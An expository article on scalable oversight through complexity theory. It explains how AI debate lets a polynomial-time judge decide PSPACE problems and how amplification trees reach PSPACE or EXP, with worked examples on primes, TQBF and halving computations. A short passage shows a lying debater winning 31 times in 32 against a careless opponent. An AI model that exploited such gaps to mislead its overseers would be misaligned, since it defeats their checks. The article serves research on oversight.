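# Complexity classes reachable by amplification trees, debate and cross-examination

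## Complexity classes and the model of the judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding an AI system for good answers when the people who train it cannot efficiently tell which answers are good. For example, a person may be unable to judge whether a very long proof holds or whether a large program hides a backdoor. Rewarding answers that look right will then train the system to produce answers that look right, even if they are wrong. Many proposed remedies use the AI systems themselves to help the person judge. Two systems may debate opposite sides in front of the person, or the person may break the question up and pass the pieces to copies of the system. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four versions of debate and rates each insufficient in some respect.

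Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or outside help needed to solve them, offers one way to compare such proposals. One models the person as an algorithm, assumes the AI systems are arbitrarily powerful, and works out which problems each arrangement can solve. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced this comparison, starting from an analogy. Tasks that a person can do, and that a system can therefore learn by imitation, correspond to the class P. Tasks that a person cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, correspond to NP. Beyond both are tasks where the answers may have flaws too subtle for an unaided person to find. A second system can point out these flaws, but its criticisms may also be flawed, as may any criticisms of them, and so on.

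### From P to RE

Each complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems. A problem here is a general question with infinitely many instances, and n is the length of a written instance.

P contains the problems that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. One example is deciding whether a matrix of whole numbers has determinant zero.

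NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs, meaning strings of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. No-answers need not have short proofs. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Anyone who has such a group can confirm it by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. The general problem, called clique, takes the size of the group as part of the input.

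The polynomial hierarchy, PH, extends NP by allowing a reply to the proof. Its second level contains the questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that for the instance q there is some x such that the polynomial-time check H accepts for every reply y. One such question is whether, for a given circuit and number k, some circuit with at most k gates computes the same function. Here x is the smaller circuit and y is an input on which the two might differ. Each further level adds one more alternation of "for some" and "for all", and PH is the union of all the levels. P is level zero and NP is level one.

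PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is deciding who wins from a given position in Go, on a board of any size but with a limit on the number of turns. A program can play out every continuation one at a time, erasing each from memory before starting the next.

EXP is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time, up to 2 raised to a polynomial in n. One example is deciding whether a program answers "yes" on a given input within t steps, where t is written in binary. Running the program for t steps gives the answer, but this can take exponential time, since 300 binary digits are enough to write a t of about 10⁹⁰. NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P. Its yes-answers have exponentially long proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. One example is deciding whether square tiles of given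 types, with coloured edges that must match, can cover a square floor whose side length is written in binary. Here the proof is a full layout of the tiles, which the algorithm checks for matching edges.

The last two classes have no time limits. R contains every problem for which some program always halts with the right answer. One such problem is deciding the truth of statements about whole numbers that use addition, equality, logical connectives and quantifiers but no multiplication. RE contains every problem for which some program eventually confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The halting problem, whether a given program ever stops, is in RE because one can run the program and wait. It is not in R because no general method can tell whether a machine halts, even when the machine starts on a blank tape, as Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025).

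### Two complete problems

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. If a judge can do the translation, a protocol that handles the complete problem handles the entire class.

For PSPACE the standard choice is TQBF, which Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, calls QBF-SAT. An instance is a logical formula in which "for some" or "for all" governs every variable, and the question is whether the whole statement is true. A tiny instance is

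∀x ∃y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y).

The part after the quantifiers holds exactly when x and y differ. The statement is true because, for either value of x, y can take the other. Swapping the quantifiers to ∃y ∀x makes it false, because no single y differs from both values of x. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations of values, but a program that checks them depth first needs to store only the current value of each variable and a little bookkeeping.

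Succinct-SAT plays the same role for NEXP. Ordinary satisfiability, the classic NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause of a formula true. In Succinct-SAT the formula is too large to write down, so the instance is a small circuit that produces any clause on request. Suppose the circuit takes a two-bit number i and one further bit b. If b is 0 it outputs the clause (xᵢ ∨ xᵢ₊₁), and if b is 1 it outputs (¬xᵢ ∨ ¬xᵢ₊₁), where the index after 3 is 0. Together the eight clauses require four variables in a ring to differ from their neighbours, and the assignment 0, 1, 0, 1 satisfies them. If i has 100 bits instead, the circuit still does little more than add one to a number, but the formula has 2¹⁰⁰ variables. The ring has an obvious regular solution, but other instances may be satisfiable only by assignments with no short description. The only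 evident proof of a "yes" is then a table of exponential length, which a polynomial-time judge could not read in full.

### Proved and unproved separations

The classes form a chain:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ R ⊆ RE.

Most of these inclusions have one-line proofs. PH lies inside PSPACE because a program can try every x, and for each x every y, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with polynomially many bits of memory has only exponentially many states. If it repeats a state, it loops forever, so if it halts, it does so in exponential time. NEXP lies inside R because a program can try every exponentially long proof in turn.

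Showing that two classes differ is much harder, and the main tool is diagonalisation. To see that P differs from EXP, let D be a program that takes the text of another program M, of length n, and runs M on that text for 2ⁿ steps. If M answers in that time, D gives the opposite answer; otherwise D answers "no". D runs in exponential time. Suppose some polynomial-time M solved the same problem as D. Padding M's text with enough empty comments makes 2ⁿ exceed M's running time. Given the padded text, D runs M to the end and gives the opposite answer, so M does not solve D's problem. NP differs from NEXP for a related reason, but the argument takes more care because there is no easy way to turn the absence of a proof into a proof. Such hierarchy theorems also separate NEXP from R, and Turing's theorem on halting separates R from RE.

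So at least one of the inclusions between P and EXP is strict, and so is at least one between NP and NEXP, but nobody has proved which. P versus NP, P versus PSPACE, PSPACE versus EXP, EXP versus NEXP and PSPACE versus NEXP all remain open. In one place, Irving and colleagues write that the problems of counting solutions are strictly contained in PSPACE, but this is also only a conjecture.

These gaps affect what one may claim for a protocol. A protocol that solves everything in EXP provably outdoes a polynomial-time judge working alone, but one that solves everything in PSPACE outdoes that judge only if P ≠ PSPACE. Likewise, a NEXP protocol provably exceeds what a judge can confirm from a single short proof, but its advantage over a PSPACE protocol depends on PSPACE ≠ NEXP, which complexity theorists believe but have not proved, according to Fortnow (2026) in *Open No More*.

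AI solved many old problems in the autumn of 2026, and two of the results bear on P versus NP. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It shows that the permanent, a polynomial that differs from the determinant only in lacking minus signs, cannot be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications. Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had earlier lowered it from 97% to 95% when the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability with three-variable clauses takes time exponential in the number of variables. That refutation does not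 put the problem in P, since a running time can be less than exponential and still grow faster than every polynomial.

Aaronson and Fortnow disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he now felt a proof was not far off. On 3 December, Fortnow still did not expect one in his lifetime, from people or machines. It is easier to gauge how far researchers are from separating P from PSPACE. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), Ryan Williams proved that any computation of t steps can run in memory of roughly the square root of t. It follows that the hardest problems solvable in linear memory need close to quadratic time. The best general lower bound on time had previously been about n log n. Separating P from PSPACE would require a lower bound above every polynomial.

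### Debate, amplification and HCH

In debate, two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they call an empirical claim. The complete case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but a single debate follows only one path through it, which the debaters choose. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

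In iterated amplification, which has no opponents, a person answers questions and can send subquestions to the current model for help. Developers train the model to imitate the person's assisted answers. The improved model then helps the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If M is the model and H(q, M) is the answer the person gives to question q while consulting M, perfect training ends at a model for which M(q) = H(q, M) on every question.

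HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised object behind that equation. In HCH, a person with a question can pass subquestions to other people, each of whom can do the same, down to questions that someone can answer unaided. In weak HCH, all messages are plain text of polynomial length. In strong HCH, a message may also contain pointers to text of any length, which the recipient can follow without reading all of the text.

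### What it means to access a class

Irving and colleagues formalize such schemes by replacing the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H that reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false. The models may have unlimited computing power, so only the supervision limits what the schemes can solve. Irving and colleagues describe the results as analogies and do not expect any practical learning algorithm to reach all of PSPACE.

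Evan Hubinger generalised the set-up in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post. He assumes that H can solve exactly the problems in P, that the training procedure and the models are arbitrarily strong, and that H can consult the models during training as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to each query. A proposal *accesses* a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy such that every model that is optimal under the resulting training objective correctly answers every instance of that problem.

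H may use a different strategy for each problem, but that strategy must make *every* optimal model correct. In the simplest case, H rewards a single model directly. For the clique problem above, suppose H gives one point for a group of mutual friends that passes the check, half a point for the reply that none exists, and nothing for a group that fails. The model then scores highest by producing a group when one exists and answering "none" otherwise, so every optimal model is right on every instance. If H gave nothing for "none", a bogus group and a truthful "none" would score the same when no group exists, and some optimal models would answer wrongly.

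The same example shows the difference between trusting an answer and verifying it. When the model replies that there is no such group, H cannot confirm this and can rely on the reply only by assuming that the model is optimal. Hubinger states this condition explicitly and adds, following Irving and colleagues, that debate reaches only NP instead of PSPACE if one counts only answers that a polynomial-time human could verify.

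"Accesses" also gives only a lower bound on a system's power. A single rewarded model does access NP, but this understates its power, because the payments just described work equally well for the question "is there *no* such group?", which may lie outside NP. Similarly, Hubinger's list first placed weak HCH at PSPACE, level with debate, and a follow-up post that July raised it to EXP. The two claims are consistent because a system that solves everything in EXP also solves everything in PSPACE.

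An equality also requires a proof that no strategy for any permitted judge lets the protocol decide a problem outside the class. Irving and colleagues title their section "DEBATE = PSPACE", but its theorem proves only one direction, that a suitable judge exists for any problem in PSPACE. The converse is much older. Drucker credits Chandra and Stockmeyer, in 1976, with the result that a problem has a polynomial-time debate system if and only if it is in PSPACE. Drucker also credits Stockmeyer and Wrathall with the matching result that debates with a fixed number k of rounds capture the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy, whichever debater speaks first.

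## How debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide PSPACE problems

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, two agents answer a question and then take turns making statements, each trying to win the judge's verdict. For a yes-or-no problem, one can fix the sides in advance, with Alice arguing for "yes" and Bob for "no". The polynomial-time judge H outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. The transcript must have polynomial length so that H has time to read it. Such a debate solves a problem if Alice can force a win on every instance whose answer is "yes" and Bob can force a win on every other instance. If the agents instead choose their own answers, an agent that plays optimally will choose the side that can force a win, so its answer will be correct.

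For any H, exactly one player can force a win. Suppose each sends one message, first x from Alice and then y from Bob. Alice can force a win if there is some x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Otherwise, for every x there is some y with H(q, x, y) = 0, and Bob can win by replying with that y. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the same reasoning works for any number of messages. So every judge defines some problem that debate solves, and the difficulty is finding a judge for the problem one cares about.

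### The ladder of quantifiers

Irving and colleagues build up to the full game by adding one message, or round, at a time.

| Rounds | Alice can force a win if | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | second level of PH | two-round games |
| n (fixed) | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 | nth level of PH | n-round games |
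| polynomially many | the same, with n growing with the length of q | PSPACE | games of variable length |

With no messages, H answers alone, and a model trained to imitate H's answers can improve on them only by removing unsystematic errors. With one message, Alice supplies a proof and H checks it, as in the earlier example where the model earned points for finding a clique.

With two messages, Bob can reply to Alice. In the earlier question of whether some circuit with at most k gates computes the same function as a given circuit, Alice writes down a circuit and Bob writes down an input. H runs both circuits on that input, and Alice wins if hers has at most k gates and the outputs agree. If her circuit computes a different function, Bob can win by naming an input where the outputs differ, but no such input exists if it computes the same one. H has no known way to find such an input quickly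 on its own.

Each further message adds a quantifier. If Bob speaks first, the formula begins with "for all", and debate solves the complementary problems at the same level. When the number of rounds is fixed at n, the messages have to be long, because single-bit messages would allow only 2ⁿ transcripts and H could try them all without help. Once the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, single bits are enough, because a player can spread a long message over many turns and H can ignore the other player's bits in between.

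Nobody has proved that extra rounds help. If P = NP, every level of the hierarchy equals P. Fortnow (2005) also notes in *Beyond NP*, a survey of Larry Stockmeyer's work, that PH can equal PSPACE only if the hierarchy stops growing at some level. If PH equaled PSPACE, TQBF would belong to some level k, and since every problem in PSPACE translates into TQBF, debates with k rounds would solve them all.

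### TQBF as a game

TQBF, the problem of deciding whether a fully quantified formula is true, has nearly the same structure as a debate. Alice picks the value of each "for some" variable and Bob the value of each "for all" variable, in the order they appear in the formula. H then substitutes the values, and Alice wins if the part after the quantifiers is true. In the earlier formula ∀x ∃y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y), Bob picks x and Alice wins by giving y the opposite value. If the quantifiers are swapped, Alice picks y first and Bob wins by giving x the same value.

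Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 7*, sets students a slightly longer case:

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ (x₂ ∧ y₂).

This statement is false, because Bob can set both of his variables to 0, which makes both brackets false whatever Alice does.

In general, Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true. A true "for some" statement has at least one value that keeps the rest true, and Alice picks it. A true "for all" statement stays true whichever value Bob picks. If the formula is false, Bob can force a win by the same argument. H only has to evaluate the formula with the chosen values, which takes polynomial time. For any other problem in PSPACE, H first translates the instance into a quantified formula and then judges the same game.

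That completes the proof that debate solves every problem in PSPACE, provided that TQBF is PSPACE-complete. Irving and colleagues cite Michael Sipser's textbook for this fact. The proof of completeness repeatedly halves a long computation, a method that is easier to follow in their example about prime numbers.

### Counting the primes up to 32

There are 11 primes up to 32: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31. Suppose Alice claims there are 12, and the judge has time to test one number for primality but not all 32. Alice must say how many of her 12 primes lie in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives her count for the upper half. Bob then disputes one of the halves. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until the disputed range contains a single number.

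| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 11 | 6 in 1–16, 6 in 17–32 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 5 | 3 in 17–24, 3 in 25–32 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 25–28, 2 in 29–32 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 25–26, 0 in 27–28 | 25–26 |
| 25–26 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 25, 0 for 26 | 25 |

After five halvings, Alice is defending the claim that 25 is prime. The judge tests the claim, finds that 25 is not prime, and declares Bob the winner.

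A different split would not have helped Alice, because her two counts must add up to the count she is defending. If that count is wrong, at least one of the two is also wrong, and Bob can dispute it. If she had claimed 8 primes up to 16 and 4 above, both counts would have been wrong and Bob could have disputed either. Her best opening claim is the true count, 11. If she then gives the true count every time, each of Bob's choices leads to a true claim about a single number, and she wins.

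For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the game takes n halvings, and the judge does n subtractions and one primality test. With n = 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, and even the fastest exact counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take more than 10⁴⁵ steps. The debaters have to do this counting, because Bob must know which of Alice's counts is wrong. Players with unlimited computing power can do it, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies protocols in which an honest player with limited power can also win.

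### Halving a long computation

Counting splits into independent parts, but halving also works for a computation in which every step depends on the one before. Suppose that a deterministic program runs for 2ᵏ steps and that its state (the contents of its memory and its place in the instructions) always fits in a polynomial number of bits. Alice gives the state at the end and the state halfway through. Bob disputes one of the halves, Alice gives the state at the middle of that half, and so on. After k halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge runs.

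For example, suppose a program repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the last two digits each time. Starting from 3, it produces 9, 81, 61, 21, 41, 81, 61 and 21. Suppose Alice claims that the eighth result is 41, when it is actually 21.

- For the state after four steps, Alice truthfully gives 21. Bob disputes the second half, in which 21 supposedly leads to 41 in four steps.
- For the state after six steps, Alice gives 61 instead of 81. Both 61 and the final 41 are false, but 61 really does lead to 41 in two steps, by way of 21. So Bob must dispute the claim that 21 leads to 61 in two steps.
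- For the state after five steps, Alice truthfully gives 41. Bob disputes the claim that 41 leads to 61 in one step.

The judge squares 41, gets 1681 and keeps 81, so Bob wins. In general, if state u does not lead to state v in the claimed number of steps, then for any midpoint w, either u does not lead to w in half the steps or w does not lead to v in the other half. Otherwise, u would lead to v in the claimed number of steps.

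A program whose state fits in 100 bits can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it must repeat a state, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. A debate about the result needs only 100 halvings. In each, Alice writes 100 bits and Bob writes one, so the transcript is about 10,000 bits long. The method requires deterministic steps and states short enough to write in the transcript. If the steps were random, Alice could choose the random events so that each step looked plausible but the outcome was extremely improbable.

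This game gives a direct proof that debate solves every problem in PSPACE. Each such problem has a program that decides it using states of m bits, where m is polynomial in the length of the question. The program has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it halts, it halts within 2ᵐ steps. We can modify it to erase its memory before answering "yes" and then stay in the resulting state, so that it has only one accepting state. Alice claims that the program is in this state after 2ᵐ steps, and halving this interval m times settles whether she is right.

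Writing the game out as a formula also gives the translation into TQBF. Let Ψᵢ(u, v) be a formula that is true when state u leads to state v within 2ⁱ steps. An obvious definition is

Ψᵢ(u, v) = ∃w (Ψᵢ₋₁(u, w) ∧ Ψᵢ₋₁(w, v)),

but this contains two copies of the previous formula. After m halvings there would be 2ᵐ copies, far too many to write down. Bun avoids the doubling by letting the second player choose a half. In shortened notation, the new definition is

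Ψᵢ(u, v) = ∃w ∀(x, y) ∈ {(u, w), (w, v)} Ψᵢ₋₁(x, y).

There is now only one copy, so each halving adds a number of symbols proportional to m, and the complete formula has length proportional to m². The debate is short for the same reason, because Alice has to be ready to defend either half but only has to defend one.

### Why debate cannot go beyond PSPACE

For the converse, a backtracking search can work out in polynomial memory which player can force a win, given any polynomial-time judge H and any question. The transcript can be treated as a string of bits, each chosen by Alice or Bob, so the possible transcripts form a binary tree. The search explores this tree one branch at a time, running H at the end of each. If Alice moves next, a position is a win for her when at least one of its two continuations is, but if Bob moves next, both must be.

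The algorithm needs to store only the current transcript and the working memory for one run of H, which it clears and reuses. It always tries 0 before 1, so the transcript shows which branches it has already tried. If a player wins after writing 0, that player also wins from the position before the 0, and the algorithm moves back one bit. Otherwise it changes the 0 to a 1 and explores that branch, and whoever wins there wins from the earlier position.

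On Bun's four-variable formula, with the bits in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, the algorithm starts with 0000, which Bob wins. The last bit is his, so the algorithm doesn't need to try 0001. It goes back to Alice's second bit and tries 0010, which Bob also wins. So if Alice sets x₁ = 0, Bob can win whichever value she gives x₂. The algorithm then tries x₁ = 1, and Bob wins 1000 and 1010 as well. This shows that the formula is false after trying only 4 of the 16 transcripts and storing one at a time. For longer debates, the number of transcripts to try can grow exponentially, but the memory needed stays polynomial.

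The argument depends on the polynomial limit on the length of the game. Checkers on an N × N board has simple rules and positions that are short to describe, but games can be very long. Deciding who can win is PSPACE-complete if the number of turns has a polynomial limit. Without a limit, it is EXP-complete, as J. M. Robson proved in 1984. Fortnow uses this example to show that games can be provably intractable, since P differs from EXP.

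### The theory of alternation

Complexity theorists knew the equivalence of polynomial-length games and PSPACE long before anyone proposed debate for supervising AI. According to Fortnow, Albert Meyer and his student Larry Stockmeyer introduced the polynomial hierarchy in 1972, while trying to classify the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is the shortest of its equivalents. They later proved that TQBF is complete for PSPACE, using the halving technique from Savitch's theorem. That theorem concerns programs that may guess their next step and that answer "yes" if at least one sequence of guesses leads to "yes". Savitch showed that an ordinary program can do the same work with at most the square of the memory, so guessing does not enlarge PSPACE.

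The University of Washington's *Lecture 29* presents that proof as a game between a player who claims "I have a path" and one who replies "I doubt it". The path runs through the program's possible states, from the starting state to an accepting one. The first player names a state in the middle of the path, and the second challenges one half, as Alice and Bob do.

The general theory followed in 1976 in two papers at the same conference, one by Ashok Chandra and Stockmeyer and the other by Dexter Kozen. *Alternation* (1981), by all three, combined the results. Instead of two players, their model has one machine that may have several possible next steps. In an existential state the machine accepts if at least one next step leads to acceptance, and in a universal state it accepts only if all of them do. The nondeterministic machines that define NP have only existential states. One can picture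 an alternating machine as a process that starts a new process for each possible next step and combines their results, with "or" in existential states and "and" in universal ones. In a debate, Alice makes the existential choices and Bob the universal ones.

Chandra and colleagues prove an inclusion for each of the two directions above. An ordinary program can simulate T steps of an alternating machine by searching the tree of possibilities, which takes memory proportional to T. An alternating machine can simulate a program with memory S by repeatedly halving the program's run. It halves the run about S times and writes down a state of about S bits each time, so the simulation takes time proportional to S². Squaring a polynomial gives another polynomial, so alternating polynomial time is exactly PSPACE.

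The word "debate" was in use before 2018. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) describe two candidates debating in front of a voter who is too busy to hear more than a little of what they say. Drucker describes an interactive proof as a debate in which one player sends only random strings. Shamir proved that this is still enough to decide every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues contributed the idea of treating the judge as a model of a person and the two players as AI systems in training.

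### What one path shows about the tree

In all these games, the judge reads only one path through the tree of possible moves and replies. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but a single game between strong players is still evidence about which move is best.

Condon and colleagues define a strategy for Alice as a part of the tree that contains one continuation wherever it is her turn and every continuation wherever it is Bob's. A strategy for Bob is the reverse. The two strategies share exactly one complete path, which is the debate. To prove to the judge that she can force a win, Alice would have to show her entire strategy and let the judge check every ending. In the prime game, Bob's five choices give 32 endings. With numbers up to 2³⁰⁰, there would be 2³⁰⁰ endings.

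The judge needs to check only one ending if the players choose their moves well. Suppose Alice can force a win from the start. On each of her turns, she can move to a position from which she can still force a win, and no move by Bob can prevent her from doing so. The debate therefore ends with a win for Alice, and the verdict on this one path matches the value of the whole tree. If the correct answer is "no", the same reasoning applies to Bob.

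The verdict is correct as long as the player defending the correct answer (the honest player) plays well, even if the opponent blunders or cheats. But nobody knows in advance which player is honest, so anyone who relies on the verdict has to assume that either player would play well if it were defending the correct answer.

Without that assumption, the transcript is almost worthless. Suppose Alice again claims 12 primes and gives the same splits as before, but Bob picks a half at random each time. Once he picks a half with a true count, Alice tells the truth from then on. Only one of the 32 possible paths ends at 25, so Alice wins with probability 31/32. With numbers up to 2ⁿ, Bob would catch a lie of this kind with probability only 1/2ⁿ. Otherwise, the judge would notice nothing wrong, because the sums would all be correct and the last number would be as Alice claimed, just as in a debate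 she won honestly.

An honest player's mistakes are just as damaging. Suppose Alice correctly claims 11 primes but says that 5 are up to 16 and 6 are above. The true counts are 6 and 5, so Bob can win by disputing either half.

The judge must also let a single refuted point decide the debate. Bob wins the prime game by addressing only one of the 32 numbers, because Alice's answer commits her to all of them. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating, where speakers lose credit for leaving arguments unanswered. In their example about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If Alice objects that a passport will not arrive in time for Bali, Bob has to respond, perhaps by pointing out that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice instead changes her answer to Hawaii, she should lose, because she has conceded that Alaska was not the best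 choice. Human judges may find such rules unnatural. Irving and colleagues expect that if Bob makes one moving argument and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, a judge may be tempted to keep believing the moving one.

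## What trees of recursive questions can compute

In iterated amplification, the judge H works from the model's answers to subquestions instead of watching two opponents. Irving and colleagues expect debate and amplification to have similar power in theory, because PSPACE can be described equivalently as either games of polynomial length between two opponents or recursion of polynomial depth. Hubinger later showed that amplification accesses EXP even with plain text messages, and most complexity theorists believe that EXP is larger than PSPACE. Both claims are correct, and they don't conflict because they apply to recursion of different depths.

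### Weak HCH as a fixed point

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the model learns from a team made up of H and several copies of the model. At the start the model answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions that H answers without help. H can then use the model's answers to those questions to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. Hubinger, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), calls training the model to imitate the team's answers "imitative amplification".

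Perfect training ends at the fixed point M(q) = H(q, M). If we replace each call to M with a copy of H that has its own access to M, and do the same inside every copy, we get the HCH tree. In weak HCH, the copies exchange only short plain text.

Our proofs need one time limit that applies to every copy of H in the tree. Let n be the length of the question at the top and p a fixed polynomial. Every copy of H must finish within p(n) steps, counting the time it spends writing subquestions and reading replies but not the time M takes to produce the replies. So no copy asks more than p(n) subquestions, and no message is longer than p(n). If each copy's limit depended instead on the length of the question it received, each copy could ask a question twice as long, and a hundred levels down the questions could be 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as the one at the top.

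The equation M(q) = H(q, M) can have several solutions or none. In a comment on Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), the user cousin_it pointed out that the process probably has many fixed points, some weird. For example, if H answers q by asking M the same question and repeating the reply, every answer to q satisfies the equation. If H gives the opposite of the reply, no answer does. Neither problem arises if every branch of the tree ends in a question that H answers without help. The answers at the ends then determine the answers one level up, and so on to the top.

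The depth of the tree also matters for training. Suppose training proceeds in rounds, and at the end of each round M imitates the team perfectly. After one round, M is right about the questions that H can answer alone. After t rounds, it is right about every question whose tree has at most t levels. A real model may generalise faster, and Christiano and colleagues note that it may solve the task in a completely different way from the human's decomposition. But the idealised argument guarantees a correct answer only once the number of rounds reaches the depth of the tree.

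### Polynomial depth gives exactly PSPACE

Suppose the tree has at most d(n) levels, for some polynomial d. A program can then find the answer at the top in polynomial memory by running the copies of H one at a time, depth first. When a copy asks a subquestion, the program pauses that copy, runs a new copy on the subquestion, erases the new copy once it has answered, and resumes the old one. At any moment the program stores only the copies on one path down the tree, which takes roughly d(n) × p(n) bits. For example, if every copy needs 1,000 bits and asks two subquestions, a tree with 100 levels contains 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 copies, but the program needs only about 100,000 bits. The program may take exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

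For the other direction, H can solve TQBF by splitting on the first variable. If the formula begins with ∀x, H asks whether the rest is true when x = 0 and whether it is true when x = 1, and answers "yes" if both replies are "yes". If the formula begins with ∃x, one "yes" is enough. Once no variables are left, H evaluates the formula directly. Take the earlier example

∀x ∃y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y).

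Setting x = 0 reduces the formula to ∃y y, and setting x = 1 reduces it to ∃y ¬y. Each of these formulas goes to a separate copy, which tries both values of y and finds one that works. Both copies reply "yes", so the copy at the top does too. A formula with v variables needs v + 1 levels. H can translate any other problem in PSPACE into TQBF, so trees of polynomial depth solve every problem in the class.

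In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model to split satisfiability puzzles this way. These puzzles are formulas in which every quantifier is "for some". Each call gives one variable a value and passes the puzzle to a fresh copy of the model, then tries the other value if the reply is "no". The model answered 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones correctly. On hard puzzles, which had more clauses than any in its training, it got 64% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

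H can also halve a long computation, as the players did in debate. To find out where state u leads in 2ᵏ steps, H asks where u leads in half that number of steps. If the reply is w, H then asks where w leads in the same number of steps, and passes on the reply. For the earlier program that squares a number and keeps the last two digits, starting from 3, the tree for eight steps is:

```
3, 8 steps: 21
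├── 3, 4 steps: 21
│   ├── 3, 2 steps: 81
│   │   ├── 3, 1 step: 9
│   │   └── 9, 1 step: 81
│   └── 81, 2 steps: 21
│       ├── 81, 1 step: 61
│       └── 61, 1 step: 21
└── 21, 4 steps: 21
    ├── 21, 2 steps: 81
    │   ├── 21, 1 step: 41
    │   └── 41, 1 step: 81
    └── 81, 2 steps: 21
        ├── 81, 1 step: 61
        └── 61, 1 step: 21
```

The eight copies at the bottom each square one number, and the other seven only pass numbers along. In general, 2ᵏ steps need k + 1 levels. A program for a problem in PSPACE halts within 2ᵐ steps for some m polynomial in n, so m + 1 levels are enough. Unlike in debate, the midpoint comes from another copy and no opponent checks it, so one wrong square at the bottom can make the answer at the top wrong.

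Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy tasks, one of which was to apply a permutation of 64 items up to 64 times. This task also splits in half, because applying a permutation 64 times is the same as applying it 32 times and then 32 times more. A hand-written algorithm replaced the human. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues add that these experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

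### Short questions about a computation too large to write down

Halving works only if the state of the program fits in a message. A program for a problem in EXP may use exponentially many memory cells, and H could not write down their contents. Hubinger's follow-up post of July 2020 avoids this problem by using questions about one cell at a time, a strategy Hubinger had first used for market making, a different training scheme. A reader had sketched a similar proof in the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, with questions such as whether cell x has value y at time t.

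The strategy treats the program as a Turing machine, which has a row of cells, a head over one of them, and a finite list of rules. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies. The rule gives the symbol to write in that cell, the next state, and whether the head moves one cell left, one cell right or not at all. H needs to answer only two kinds of question.

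- *What are the state and the symbol under the head at time i?* H asks for the state and the symbol under the head at time i − 1, and for the symbols in the two neighbouring cells. The rule then gives the new state and shows which of the three cells the head is now over.
- *What symbol is j cells to the right of the head at time i?* (For cells to the left, j is negative.) H asks for the state and the symbol under the head at time i − 1, and looks up what the machine did next. If it has just written to the cell in question, the rule gives the answer. Otherwise the cell has not changed, so H asks for its symbol at time i − 1, after adjusting j for the head's move.

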